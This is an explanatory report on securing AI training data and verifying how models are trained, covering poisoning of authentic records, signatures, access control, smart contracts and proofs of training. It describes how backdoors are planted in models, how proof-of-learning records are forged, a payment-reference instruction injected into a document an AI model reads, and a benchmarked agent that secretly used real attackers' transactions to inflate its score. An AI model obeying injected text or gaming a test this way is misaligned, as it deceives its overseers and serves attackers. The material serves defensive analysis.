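He can still influence what appears on the statement his bank issues. He could borrow money from a friend for a month, and every line of the statement would be genuine. If statements include messages from people who send money, a friend could pay him one cent and put an instruction to the AI model in the payment reference. The oracle would deliver that instruction with proof that it came from the bank.

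Authentic training data can also be poisoned. If a hospital's website lets patients describe their own symptoms, an attacker with several patient accounts can write a trigger phrase into authentic records. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a crude backdoor, so an attacker might be able to submit enough poisoned records even if data are accepted only from an approved list of reputable hospitals. An attacker can also choose which genuine records to submit. Records from a thousand real patients who had an unusual reaction to a drug could mislead a model even if every record were accurate.

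Researchers still have no measure of how much room a cheat has left in a given system, and Allen and colleagues expect any such measure to differ by field. For the loan model, what a cheat can do depends on the bank's transaction system and how the bank produces statements. For a medical model, a tester would have to find out which parts of a record patients can write, how many accounts one person can open and how many records each account can supply.

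### Faithful records of false things

Suppose an attacker bribes a doctor at one of the four hospitals to plant a backdoor by adding a trigger phrase and a harmless diagnosis to the notes of 300 patients. The hospital then builds its Merkle tree, signs the root and posts it to a blockchain. As with the false penicillin entry, every check the developer makes succeeds. Stronger keys or more copies of the log would not help, because the doctor changed the notes before the hospital hashed them.

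The records of origin become useful once somebody discovers the fraud. They show which hospital issued the poisoned notes and on which day, and the hospital cannot plausibly blame the developer for inserting them. If the notes also carry the doctor's signature, investigators can find everything else the doctor signed. The developer can then remove those records and work out which models need retraining. The risk of being traced may deter an employee who expects an investigation, but it deters an outsider with a stolen login much less, because the trail leads to the login's owner.

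In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published guidance on securing the data behind AI systems. It recommends hashes and digital signatures, and ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that it also tells organisations to verify provenance when they collect data and to carry out quality control. In the bribery case the data pass the provenance check, so any protection has to come from quality control. A reviewer might notice an odd phrase repeated in one doctor's notes, but a careful attacker would choose a phrase that looks ordinary in medical notes.

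Photographs raise the same difficulty. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or an editing program can attach content credentials to a file, which are signed statements about its origin and editing history. Allen and colleagues describe a simple way to get valid credentials for an AI-generated image. Someone displays the image on a high-resolution screen and photographs the screen with a camera that signs its pictures. The credentials would then identify the file as a photograph from a physical camera. They offer this as a thought experiment and do not report a trial, but no step requires breaking the cryptography.

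Every signed statement in that file could be correct, including that the camera took the picture at the recorded time and that nobody has edited it since. The viewer's mistake is to infer that the scene on the screen took place. Allen and colleagues note that text has the same loophole, because a person can retype an AI-generated essay in an editor that certifies human authorship.

Genuine pictures can also lack valid credentials. If a website strips the credentials from a news photograph, or changes the image so much that it no longer matches any record, its history is lost. Most tools and platforms do not support such records at all. A developer who trained only on images with valid credentials would therefore exclude most real photographs and still accept the photographed screen.

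Checking whether a record is true requires a second source that did not get its information from the first. If a pharmacy's records show that a patient has taken penicillin several times without harm, the hospital's penicillin allergy entry may be wrong. Signatures can prove that one record came from the hospital and the other from the pharmacy, but not that the two are independent. If the pharmacy copied its allergy list from the hospital, any error in the copied list will appear in both records, and both signatures will still be valid.

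## Access control and smart contracts

A signature shows the developer which hospital issued a record, but it doesn't stop a stranger from reading the record or an employee from overwriting it. Access control, the set of rules about who may do what with the data, is meant to prevent both. Any hospital can enforce such rules in an ordinary database, but many proposals for AI data put them in a smart contract, a program that a blockchain's computers run, so that no single administrator can change or ignore them.

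### Four kinds of permission

"Access" covers at least four permissions, and each gives an attacker a different opportunity:

| Permission | Who might need it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | A doctor treating the patient | Leak records, or study them to write poisoned ones that blend in |
| Contribute | A clinic that adds new records | Poison the training data |
| Change | A records officer who corrects errors | Alter or delete records that were sound when they arrived |
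| Compute | A developer training a model | Run a program that extracts records or overloads the system |

Encryption mainly restricts reading. A hospital that encrypts its records well but lets every employee add new ones has done little to prevent backdoors. Separating permission to add records from permission to change them also limits what a thief can do with a stolen login. If doctors can add notes but not change old ones, a thief using a doctor's login can insert false notes but cannot erase the true ones.

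Access rules protect data only where someone enforces them. In the split-view attack, the buyer of an expired domain could replace the images hosted there without the dataset maintainer's permission, because the maintainer had never controlled them. The rules also do not stop a bribed doctor from putting a trigger in notes that the doctor is allowed to write.

### One request from start to finish

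Bartakke, Salunke and Rathod, in *Blockchain integrated AI framework for secure data sharing*, describe a fairly typical design. For one of the hospitals it would work like this:

1. The hospital encrypts a file on its own machine with AES-256, a standard cipher, and uploads the encrypted file to IPFS.
2. It records the file's hash, its owner and the access rules on the Ethereum blockchain.
3. A developer asks to analyse the file. The contract compares the request with the rules and allows or refuses it.
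4. The blockchain records the attempt, whether or not it succeeded.
5. If the contract allows the request, the developer's software uses the hash to fetch the encrypted file.

The developer still needs the key. The contract cannot store it, because anyone can read data on a public blockchain. If one company keeps the key, that company decides who reads the data, regardless of the contract's rules.

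Threshold key release divides this power among several holders. Suppose the four hospitals and a university each hold one share of the key, and any three shares can rebuild it. Once the contract approves a request, each holder checks the approval on the blockchain and sends its share to the developer, encrypted so that only the developer can read it. The developer combines three shares and decrypts the file.

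The mathematics resembles the erasure coding that protects files against loss, with randomness added for secrecy. If two shares are enough to recover the key, the shares are again points on a straight line. The line has a random slope, and the key is the height where it crosses the vertical axis. One point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height.

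As with a split emergency key, an attacker has to compromise three holders to read the file without permission, or stop three to block access. However, if three holders collude, they can rebuild the key without using the contract, and the blockchain will contain no record that they read the file. An audit log of this kind lists only requests made through the contract, so it may not show every time someone read the data.

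The AI service designed by Bartakke and colleagues needs unencrypted data, although they write that it never handles any. AES output looks random, so a model could learn nothing from it. Some computer has to decrypt the records first, and anyone who controls that computer can read them. The system also keeps a copy of the access history in MongoDB, an ordinary database. An administrator could alter that copy, and users would notice only if they compared it with the blockchain.

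Once the developer has decrypted the data, the contract cannot control that copy. The developer can keep it, sell it, or use it to train a second model that the rules forbid. If the hospital later withdraws permission, the contract will reject new requests, but the developer still has the file and the key. The hospital can encrypt future versions with a new key, but this does not protect the old version. Because anyone can download the encrypted file from IPFS, a person who steals the key years later may be able to read a copy saved today.

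### Sending the program to the data

A hospital can avoid giving out copies of its data by letting a developer's program run where the data are. This is called compute-to-data. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) explains that Ocean Protocol, a data marketplace built on Ethereum, offers it. A provider sells "datatokens", each representing access to a particular dataset, and the buyer receives only the program's result, such as a trained model. Smart contracts manage the tokens, while the computation takes place outside the blockchain.

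This separates permission to compute from permission to read, but the program's output can still leak the data. A dishonest developer could submit a program that supposedly trains a model but actually copies every patient's record into the weights file. The hospital therefore has to approve each program or inspect its output. Honest training can also leak some data, since models sometimes memorise individual examples.

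Compute-to-data may make poisoning harder to discover. A developer with a copy of the notes can search them for an odd phrase that one doctor keeps repeating, but under compute-to-data the developer never sees the notes and can search them only with programs that the hospital allows. The hospital also runs the computation, so it could use different records from those it advertised, or alter the finished model. Compute-to-data mainly protects the provider from the buyer, so the buyer needs other evidence that the provider behaved honestly.

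Mafrur argues that many AI projects with their own tokens copy the structure of centralised services and add a token for payment and voting. This criticism partly applies here, because a hospital could run approved programs on its own server and return the results without issuing a token. The marketplace helps strangers find and pay one another, but that has little to do with preventing tampering.

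### How large a deposit has to be

A smart contract can penalise misuse of a decrypted file but can't prevent it. Each participant pays a deposit, which the contract confiscates if someone later proves that the participant cheated. Blockchain developers call the deposit a stake and the penalty slashing.

Suppose cheating brings a gain G, the system catches a cheat with probability p, and a cheat who is caught loses the deposit D and gets none of the gain. The average profit from cheating is:

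(1 − p) × G − p × D

Cheating loses money on average only if this is below zero, which means:

D > G(1 − p) / p

If cheating gains $1,000 (G) and the chance of being caught is 5% (p), the deposit must exceed $19,000 to deter cheating. If the cheat keeps the gain even after being caught, the deposit must exceed G/p, or $20,000.

The formula works well when cheating is easy to detect, as when a Filecoin operator stops submitting storage proofs. If p, the chance of detection, is 99%, a deposit of just over $10 is enough to deter cheating that would gain $1,000, but if p is 1%, the deposit has to exceed $99,000.

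Large deposits also burden honest participants. At an interest rate of 5%, locking up $19,000 for a year costs $950, almost as much as a participant would earn from the cheating the deposit is meant to prevent. If the system wrongly penalises 1% of honest contributions, the average loss is another $190 per contribution. Small clinics that earn less than these costs from their records have no reason to take part, and the hospitals that remain may be those with the most to gain from cheating.

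The formula is hard to apply to backdoors because the attacker's gain usually comes from outside the system, where the contract's designer can't see it. If a fraudster could make $1 million by getting a diagnostic model to declare ill people healthy for life insurance, the deposit would have to exceed $19 million at p = 5%. An attacker who wants to damage a rival or another country may not be interested in money, and then no deposit is certain to be enough.

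The other difficulty is that p may be close to zero, and the deposit needed grows without limit as p approaches zero. Ersoy and colleagues' pipeline backdoor hardly affected the model's ordinary performance, so monitoring that performance would not have given anyone grounds to take the attacker's deposit. If the contract returns deposits when training ends, p should count only cheats caught by then, because there is nothing left to confiscate if someone finds the backdoor a year later.

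Someone also has to report cheating to the contract. If a committee decides whether cheating took place, an attacker can bribe its members to overlook a backdoor or penalise an honest hospital. A deposit is most useful against an offence that software can check automatically, and software can check storage proofs much more easily than it can detect poisoned medical notes.

### What the prototypes tested

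Published prototypes tend to show that the contracts run and refuse the requests they should. In a recent example, *Blockchain-Based Trusted Data Sharing Framework for Secure and Auditable AI Model Training* (Amin, 2026) describes a design that keeps datasets outside the blockchain and records their hashes, owners and access rules on it. Amin tested the design in a simulated environment with synthetic data.

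The blockchain used about 3 to 5 kilobytes per dataset, while the datasets ranged from 100 megabytes to 2 gigabytes. Hash checks, contract decisions and log entries each took less than a tenth of a second on average. These times suggest that such checks would not slow training much, though a real blockchain shared by several organisations might be slower.

Amin tested access control with sets of 200, 500 and 1,000 requests, of which 18, 43 and 86 respectively broke the rules. Some of these came from users with no claim to the dataset, and others exceeded the user's role or arrived outside permitted hours. The contract refused every request that broke the rules. None of the tests involved a stolen login, a bribed administrator or an attempt to find a flaw in the contract. Amin writes that the perfect scores follow from how the system was designed and are not evidence of security against real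 attackers.

Amin reports 99% "verification accuracy" in detecting altered files for 100, 200 and 500 datasets, but each figure is only the share of datasets that passed the check. With 100 datasets, 99 passed and the system flagged one as altered. If Amin had altered half the datasets and the system had caught every one, the same calculation would have given 50%. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the system misses an altered file, although a correct hash check should almost never miss one.

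Amin also rates the reliability of a model trained with the framework as "high" and a traditionally trained model as "medium", but these are qualitative labels. Amin leaves a comparison of model performance on clean and poisoned data to future work, although this is the most important missing test for a system meant to make training trustworthy.

### Assessing data before buying them

Data markets have a problem that access rules alone can't solve. A developer doesn't want to pay for useless records, but a hospital that shows them to the developer has already given away what it was selling. Wong, Torkamani and colleagues (2026), in *PrivaDE*, propose a way to score a dataset's usefulness while keeping most of the data and the model secret:

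1. The developer can first train a smaller model that imitates the original, to reduce the work. The developer then cuts the model into three blocks and reveals only the middle one to the hospital.
2. The hospital commits to every item in the dataset and picks a small representative subset. The developer chooses items at random, and for each one the hospital supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it is close to something in the subset.
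3. They run the model on the subset, with a zero-knowledge proof that the computation was correct.
4. They calculate the score jointly, using a method that keeps each side's inputs secret from the other.

The score combines the model's error on the subset, its uncertainty and the variety of the items, for example as a weighted sum. A smart contract can hold deposits from both sides, penalise whoever withdraws or deviates, and release the payment once the checks succeed.

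The threat model, the attacks the design is supposed to withstand, is demanding in some respects, since it lets either side break the protocol's rules in any way. The honest side will detect this and stop. But the security proof assumes that the dishonest side is fixed before the protocol starts, and it allows some information, including the middle block, to leak on purpose because hiding everything would be too slow.

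Wong and colleagues report that the part both sides carry out together takes up to 15 minutes for models with millions of parameters, and can take as little as 45 seconds for LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. These times exclude advance preparation. They are practical for a large purchase of medical images, but many language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

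PrivaDE assumes that the data are authentic and relevant, and suggests signatures from the original source as evidence. It does not aim to detect poisoned data, and its score may even favour them, because a large error is treated as a sign that the model has something to learn. Suppose the model gives a 99% probability to the correct diagnosis and 1% to the wrong one. A common measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the label, which gives 0.01 for the correct label and 4.6 for the false one. A hospital could therefore raise its score by falsifying its labels.

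A dishonest hospital could also put honest examples in the subset and falsify labels elsewhere, because the random test checks whether the items themselves are similar, not whether their labels are right. Even if 250 of 100,000 items are poisoned and unlike anything in the subset, 100 random checks will miss all of them about 78% of the time. A developer using PrivaDE would still need to inspect or filter the data after buying them.

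### Flaws in the contracts themselves

The case for decentralised protection depends on the protective layer being at least as hard to attack as the data. Smart contracts have a poor security record. In November 2025, an attacker stole more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service, by exploiting the way it rounded numbers. The mistake was in the contract's code, which the blockchain's computers ran correctly.

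AI agents are making such mistakes cheaper to find. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025 and asked ten AI models to attack copies of them in a simulator. At least one model succeeded on 207. The training data might have included descriptions of older attacks, so the researchers also tested the models on contracts exploited after that data ended. The three best models together exploited 19 of these, or 56%, and took $4.6 million in simulated funds. Two of the 19 contracts accounted for 92% of the money, so the total depends heavily on which contracts were in the test.

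Two models then examined 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, which would have earned an attacker $3,694 in total. Running one of the models, GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The profit would be small, but an attacker could increase it by first screening out unpromising contracts.

Both flaws were permission errors. In one contract, a function meant to let people look up their rewards also let them change their own balance. The other contract didn't check who was entitled to withdraw certain fees, so anyone could claim them. Four days after the AI found this flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. The same errors in a contract that guards medical records would let a stranger approve their own requests.

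Later tests give very different success rates, mostly because they give the AI different amounts of help:

- OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) covers 117 flaws, mostly from public auditing competitions. GPT-5.3-Codex successfully exploited 71.0% of those in the exploit test, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. The test used a clean local blockchain, without the surrounding contracts and funds of a real one.
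- Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tried five AI agents on 22 real attacks that took place after the models' release. The best agent in their detection test found 65% of the flaws, but in the exploit test no agent completed a profitable attack in any of the 110 attempts.
- Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, used copies of real blockchains as they stood before 541 past attacks. The best overall agent scored 43.7% on exploiting flaws, at $2.39 per case, but the test told it which function was faulty and what kind of mistake to look for.

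a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* shows how easily such a test can mislead. (DeFi, or decentralised finance, means trading and lending services that run on smart contracts.) An agent attacked 10 of 20 contracts successfully, until the testers noticed that it had looked up the real attacker's transactions and used them as a guide. According to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System*, the rate fell to 2 in 20 once they closed that route. It rose to 70% when they gave the agent written instructions on methods of attack, but they had drawn those instructions from the same 20 cases.

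The scoring can also be wrong. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed EVMbench and found at least four supposedly severe flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. OpenZeppelin sells human audits, and one of Peng's co-authors works for another security company, so both have some interest in doubting automated audits. Still, the result of 0 in 110 is hard to reconcile with a claim that any agent can reliably rob any contract. But it does not show that contracts are safe, because Xiao and colleagues' models found two new flaws in live contracts without hints. The rapid improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that all these figures will soon be out of date.

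Defenders can use the same agents, but repairing a contract is harder than attacking it. The best overall agent in Huang and colleagues' test scored 23.4% on repairs. Another agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases but kept legitimate transactions working in only 1.1%. A repair that locked every user out of a data supply would itself disrupt that supply.

Many contracts can't be repaired. Of the 541 in Huang and colleagues' collection, only 153 have replaceable code, so any flaws in the other 72% are permanent. Making the code replaceable solves this, but whoever holds the upgrade key can also install malicious rules, as with any emergency key.

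Deposits add to the risk. Xiao and colleagues found that what an attacker could earn depended mainly on how much money a contract held, and hardly at all on how complex its code was. A contract that stores only hashes and access rules holds nothing a thief can spend directly, but if 100 suppliers each deposit $19,000 to discourage poisoning, it holds $1.9 million.

### Stolen keys and concentrated power

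An attacker may not need a flaw in the contract. According to CryptoPotato's *AI Coding Agents Have Made All DeFi Unsafe, Security Expert Says*, OpenZeppelin put cryptocurrency companies' 2025 hacking losses at more than $3.4 billion and blamed most of them on stolen credentials, operational failures and code released between audits. In April 2026, thieves took $285 million from a service called Drift Protocol after, experts said, they had spent months deceiving people connected with it.

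The July 2024 theft from users of Bittensor, a network that rewards people for running AI models, followed the same pattern. Thieves emptied wallets holding about $8 million of the network's currency, TAO. The Opentensor Foundation, which developed the network, traced the theft to a malicious version of the Bittensor software on PyPI, a public site from which programmers install Python packages. When users unlocked their wallets with this version, it sent their keys to the thieves. Stealing the keys was much easier than defeating the computers that maintain the blockchain, and those computers accepted the thieves' transactions as valid.

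The foundation then halted the chain by putting the network's validators, the computers that approve transactions, behind a firewall and switching the system to a safe mode that blocked transfers. This probably saved users a lot of money. It also showed that one organisation could stop a supposedly decentralised network, a power that carries the same risks as an emergency key.

Power within Bittensor also depends on how much TAO people hold. Mafrur describes its system as a variant of delegated proof of stake, in which holders can lend their influence to validators, who help decide which AI models earn rewards. In 2025, Elizabeth Lui and Jiahao Sun analysed the blockchain's records for all 64 active subnetworks and found that stake and rewards were heavily concentrated. Rewards also followed stake more closely than they followed the quality of people's work.

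The distribution of stake affects how many parties an attacker must compromise. Suppose ten accounts hold 60% of the stake in a data network and 10,000 accounts share the rest. An attacker who took over the ten could win any vote decided by a majority of stake, even if the other 10,000 all voted against it. Buying that stake could be very expensive, but the attacker might be able to steal the ten accounts' keys for much less.

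### What an ordinary database could do

The four hospitals could get most of these protections without a blockchain. One of them could run a conventional database that stores each file's hash, checks requests against the agreed rules and logs every decision. Users would sign their requests, and each log entry would include the hash of the entry before it. Every evening, the other three hospitals would countersign the latest hash, so the operator could not change an old entry without being detected.

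The operator could still leave out an entry before the evening's countersigning, or let its own staff read a file without logging it. Threshold key release would prevent unlogged reads as long as fewer than three holders colluded. It doesn't require a smart contract, because each holder can keep its own copy of the rules and check the signature on a request before sending its share.

With a database, the hospitals could also fix a faulty rule the same afternoon and reverse a mistaken decision, and there would be no pool of deposits to steal. But the operator could refuse to serve one of the hospitals or go out of business, while a contract on a large public blockchain would probably keep running. Contracts are also better suited to an open market in which strangers exchange data for money and wouldn't trust any one of them to hold it.

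The prototypes don't settle which arrangement is better, because the papers compare blockchains with unusually weak alternatives. Bartakke and colleagues contrast their design with central servers that are easy to tamper with, and Amin with systems whose logs an insider can alter. Neither comparison includes a database whose logs are signed and then countersigned by an outside party. Given the same rules, such a database would also have refused all 18 improper requests in Amin's smallest test.

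## Proving how a model was trained

Signatures and access rules can show which records a hospital supplied, but not what the developer did with them. A dishonest developer could show the four hospitals a clean, signed dataset after training the diagnostic model on a copy with 250 extra, poisoned documents. A proof of training should rule this out by providing evidence that a given model resulted from a stated training procedure on committed data, such as data whose Merkle root the developer published in advance.

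Outsiders have few other ways to check how a model was trained. California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Shen and colleagues note that it is hard to confirm such a disclosure is complete, because nobody knows which missing data to test for. A proof of training avoids this problem. If training on the disclosed data alone produces exactly the released weights, the developer could not have added anything else in that training run.

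### The claim and its inputs

A complete proof of training supports one exact claim:

M = Train(D, C, r, W₀)

D is the committed data, C the training code with all its settings, r the random seed, W₀ the starting weights and M the finished model. The seed is the number from which the software generates its random choices, such as the order of the training data. The developer has to fix all four inputs because any of them could hide tampering. If W₀ is someone else's model, for example, the proof covers only the training that came afterwards, and a backdoor in that model can pass into M.

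A trainer who controls the random choices can plant a backdoor while using the right data and the right training algorithm. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. One of their constructions uses a simple kind of classifier, which might approve or refuse loans:

1. The trainer draws a large set of random waves. Each wave turns an applicant's details into a number between −1 and 1.
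2. Ordinary training gives each wave a weight. The model approves the loan if the weighted sum is positive and refuses it if the sum is negative.
3. A dishonest trainer draws the waves from a special distribution, so that adding one secret pattern to any applicant's details moves every wave by about half a cycle.
4. Moving a wave by half a cycle reverses its sign. The whole sum then changes sign, and a refusal becomes an approval.

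If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, nobody without the secret pattern can feasibly tell these waves from honestly generated ones, even with all the weights and the training data. But if the claim includes the seed and the method of generating random numbers from it, a verifier can regenerate the waves and see that they don't match.

A trainer who is allowed to choose the seed can still try thousands of seeds and keep the one that produces the most useful model for an attack. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore includes a way for the trainer to commit to a seed before training. Alternatively, the trainer can commit to the data, the code and a secret number. The verifier then announces a second number, and the two numbers together determine the seed.

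### Replaying part of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a training record that a verifier can spot-check:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights, and notes which data the model saw between checkpoints.
2. The verifier picks some of these stretches, loads the checkpoint at the start of each and repeats the training.
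3. The verifier accepts a stretch if the result is close enough to the next saved checkpoint.

Replaying every training step would take as much computation as the original training, but replaying a sample can easily miss an attack. If the developer altered one step out of 1,000 and the verifier replays 50 at random, the chance of finding it is 5%. To raise that to 95%, the verifier would have to replay 950 steps. If the developer altered ten steps, replaying 50 would find at least one of them about 40% of the time.

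An attacker could insert a backdoor in a single step by training a backdoored version of the model separately and swapping it in between two checkpoints. Such a large change in the weights would stand out, and the original scheme replays the stretches in which the weights changed most. The attacker can instead spread the change over several steps, as Ersoy and colleagues did when they added a tenth of their pipeline backdoor at a time. Random checks then have more chances to find an altered step, but each change is smaller and easier to pass off as a numerical difference that arises in honest training.

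Attackers can also forge the whole record. In *Adversarial Examples for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), the attacker starts with a finished model and invents a series of checkpoints leading to it. The attacker then slightly alters the training examples until a replay from each invented checkpoint ends close to the next one. This took much less computation than real training. A commitment to authentic data, made before training, would prevent these changes. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) described further forgeries that worked under many settings of the check, and concluded that a provable defence would need a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

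Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud add a test that doesn't require retraining. A model temporarily does better on data it has just seen, so a verifier can measure its error on the claimed data at successive checkpoints. If the error doesn't dip when the developer says the model saw those data, the claim is probably false. They report that their checks caught all the forgeries known at the time. However, the test needs a list of data to check, so it is poorly suited to finding a few hundred documents that the developer left off.

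Replay also requires the verifier to have the data and the weights. The hospitals may not want to show patient records to an auditor, and a company may not want to hand over its model. Storage is a smaller problem. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would need 14 terabytes.

### Settling disputes between two trainers

Instead of sampling, a customer can pay two trainers to do the same job and investigate only if their results differ. *Verde* (2025), from the decentralised computing company Gensyn, applies this idea to machine learning. Suppose each trainer runs a million steps, commits to a hash of the weights after every step, and arrives at a different model. A referee then finds the error as follows:

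1. The referee compares the two hashes for step 500,000. If they match, the trainers diverged later, and if not, they diverged earlier.
2. The referee halves the remaining stretch again and again. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, about 20 rounds are enough to find a step that both trainers began with the same weights and ended with different ones.
3. The same search within that step leads to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, for which the trainers agree on the inputs but not on the output.
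4. The referee carries out that operation and sees which trainer was wrong.

The referee does very little work, and if one trainer is honest, even a single step altered by the other among a million will be caught. But the customer pays for the training twice, and if the same person controls both trainers, they can submit identical false weights without causing a dispute.

A cheaper version uses one trainer, who posts the result with a deposit and gives others a limited time to challenge it. This works only if someone else has the data, the computing power and a reason to repeat the training.

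### Why honest trainers can get different weights

Both replay and disputes rely on two honest computers getting the same answer, and they often don't. Computers store most of the numbers in machine learning in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

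A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, and different chips group the terms differently, which can slightly change the result. According to *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026), compilers and rounding settings also affect the result, so there is no unique training record to check against. The differences can grow during training because each step starts from the previous step's weights. A referee who insisted on identical hashes could therefore punish an honest trainer for using a different chip.

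Verde uses a library of reproducible operators, which add numbers in the same order on every supported chip. Honest trainers who use it get identical results, but lose some speed because they can't use each chip's fastest method. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the trainer instead calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded borderline values so that an auditor can round them the same way.

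*TAO* (2025) accepts small rounding differences instead of removing them. It checks a model's answers, not its training, but rounding causes the same difficulty in both. Each operation has two tolerances: a wide one, which is the worst case calculated from the rounding rules, and a narrower one based on measurements from several chips. If someone challenges a result, the parties narrow the dispute to a single operation. The referee then checks that operation against the wide tolerance, or a committee votes using the narrow one.

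Any tolerance lets an attacker make small changes undetected, and these may add up if designers apply the same method to training. If each step can shift a weight by a millionth of its original size, a million steps in the same direction could, in the worst case, double the weight. It is unclear whether an attacker could create a working backdoor through such small shifts.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of the training itself

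A verifier can check a zero-knowledge proof without the data or the weights, and without repeating the training. Allen and colleagues point out that people in the cryptocurrency industry use the term "zero-knowledge proof" for short proofs in general, although a short proof doesn't necessarily hide anything.

The developer first expresses the training as arithmetic on whole numbers that wrap round at a very large prime. Much of the proof then concerns sums, because a neural network mostly multiplies numbers and adds up the results. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove such sums with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the developer has committed to a table containing 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that the numbers add up to 17:

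1. The developer sends the sums of the two halves, 8 and 9. The verifier checks that they add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 4. A straight line with height 8 at 0 and height 9 at 1 has height 12 at 4, so 12 is the next total to prove.
3. The developer combines the two halves of the table in the same way. The line from 3 to 2 has height −1 at 4, and the line from 5 to 7 has height 13. The verifier checks that −1 and 13 add up to 12.
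4. The verifier picks another random number, say 10. The line from −1 to 13 has height 139 there, and the verifier checks this last value against the commitment.

A developer who claimed 18 might send 8 and 10 as the two halves. The line through them has height 16 at 4, where the true line has height 12, so the next pair would also have to be false. The last value would then fail to match the committed table, unless the verifier picked a number at which the true and false lines cross. The verifier chooses from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, so the chance of this is negligible. Each round halves the table, so a million entries take 20 rounds. Random masks hide the values the developer sends.

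*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) gave the first practical protocols of this kind, for logistic regression, a simple model with roughly one weight per input. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to neural networks with a protocol called Kaizen. It proves every part of each training step, including the prediction, the correction signals and the change to each weight.

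This guarantee is strong, but producing the proof is extremely slow. Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that proving 150 passes through the training data would take 118,671 hours, or about 13.5 years. Many language models have hundreds of times as many weights as VGG-11.

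Decision trees are much cheaper to prove. XGBoost, a popular method for data in tables, builds many small trees in turn, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Melissaris and colleagues don't repeat this process. They start from the finished trees and check them:

1. They send every record through every tree, which gives the running prediction before and after each tree.
2. From these predictions they calculate the remaining errors and add them up at each branch, working from the ends of the tree towards its root.
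3. They check that every branch splits the records in the best available way and that every end point has the right value.

Once the running predictions are known, the trees can be checked in parallel. The procedure depends only on the data and the settings, so there is no random seed to manipulate. It uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, so that results do not differ between chips. In tests, this changed the model's accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

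Melissaris and colleagues also found that a dishonest developer can exploit the way numbers wrap round. Suppose the arithmetic wraps at 17, so that 3 and 20 count as the same number. In binary, 3 is 00011 and 20 is 10100. If a first digit of 1 marks a negative number, the developer can present 3 as positive by using 00011 or as negative by using 10100. The proof compares possible splits by subtracting one score from another, so a false sign could make a bad split look like the best one. With a prime such as 31, which is one less than a power of two, only zero can be written in two ways, and an extra check excludes the wrong one. The weakness can also affect proofs for models other than decision trees, so a proof system with sound cryptography can still accept a model that was not trained as claimed.

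Their proof is a live exchange between the developer and one verifier. For the largest test dataset, the two computers exchanged 154 gigabytes. If all four hospitals wanted to check such a model, the developer would have to run the exchange once with each, transferring about 616 gigabytes in total. Melissaris and colleagues suggest that smart contracts could reward provable training, but this would require a proof that anyone can check, which they leave to future work.

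Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, claim to have proved the fine-tuning of language models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, so 1,000 steps would take between five and nine hours. This would be practical, but the figures need independent confirmation. Liang and colleagues took longer, 41 to 59 seconds, to prove only the predictions of models with just over a billion weights, on a quarter as much text. Akgül and Borg's paper also contains long passages about Wi-Fi sensing that have little to do with fine-tuning.

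### Proofs about the finished weights

The "PoT" in zkLLMPoT stands for "proof of training", but the system doesn't prove any training step. It proves how well a finished model performs:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's error in predicting the next token.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test text, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it.
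4. The developer proves that the committed weights get a particular score on that text.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge this difference from earlier work. It means the computation needed doesn't depend on the length of training, so the system can handle much larger models. The times are less certain than they look, because Liang and colleagues added up measurements of separate operations on artificial numbers instead of timing complete proofs. Each proof also covers only 512 tokens, roughly a page of text. At the same rate, a test on 1,000 such passages would take 11 to 16 hours.

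Such a proof can support a claim about a model's ability. In published results that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on biomedical text lowered a model's error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could ask for proof of a similar score, but a developer could have reached that score by training on stolen patient records. A backdoored model would probably pass too, because the auditor's text is unlikely to contain the trigger.

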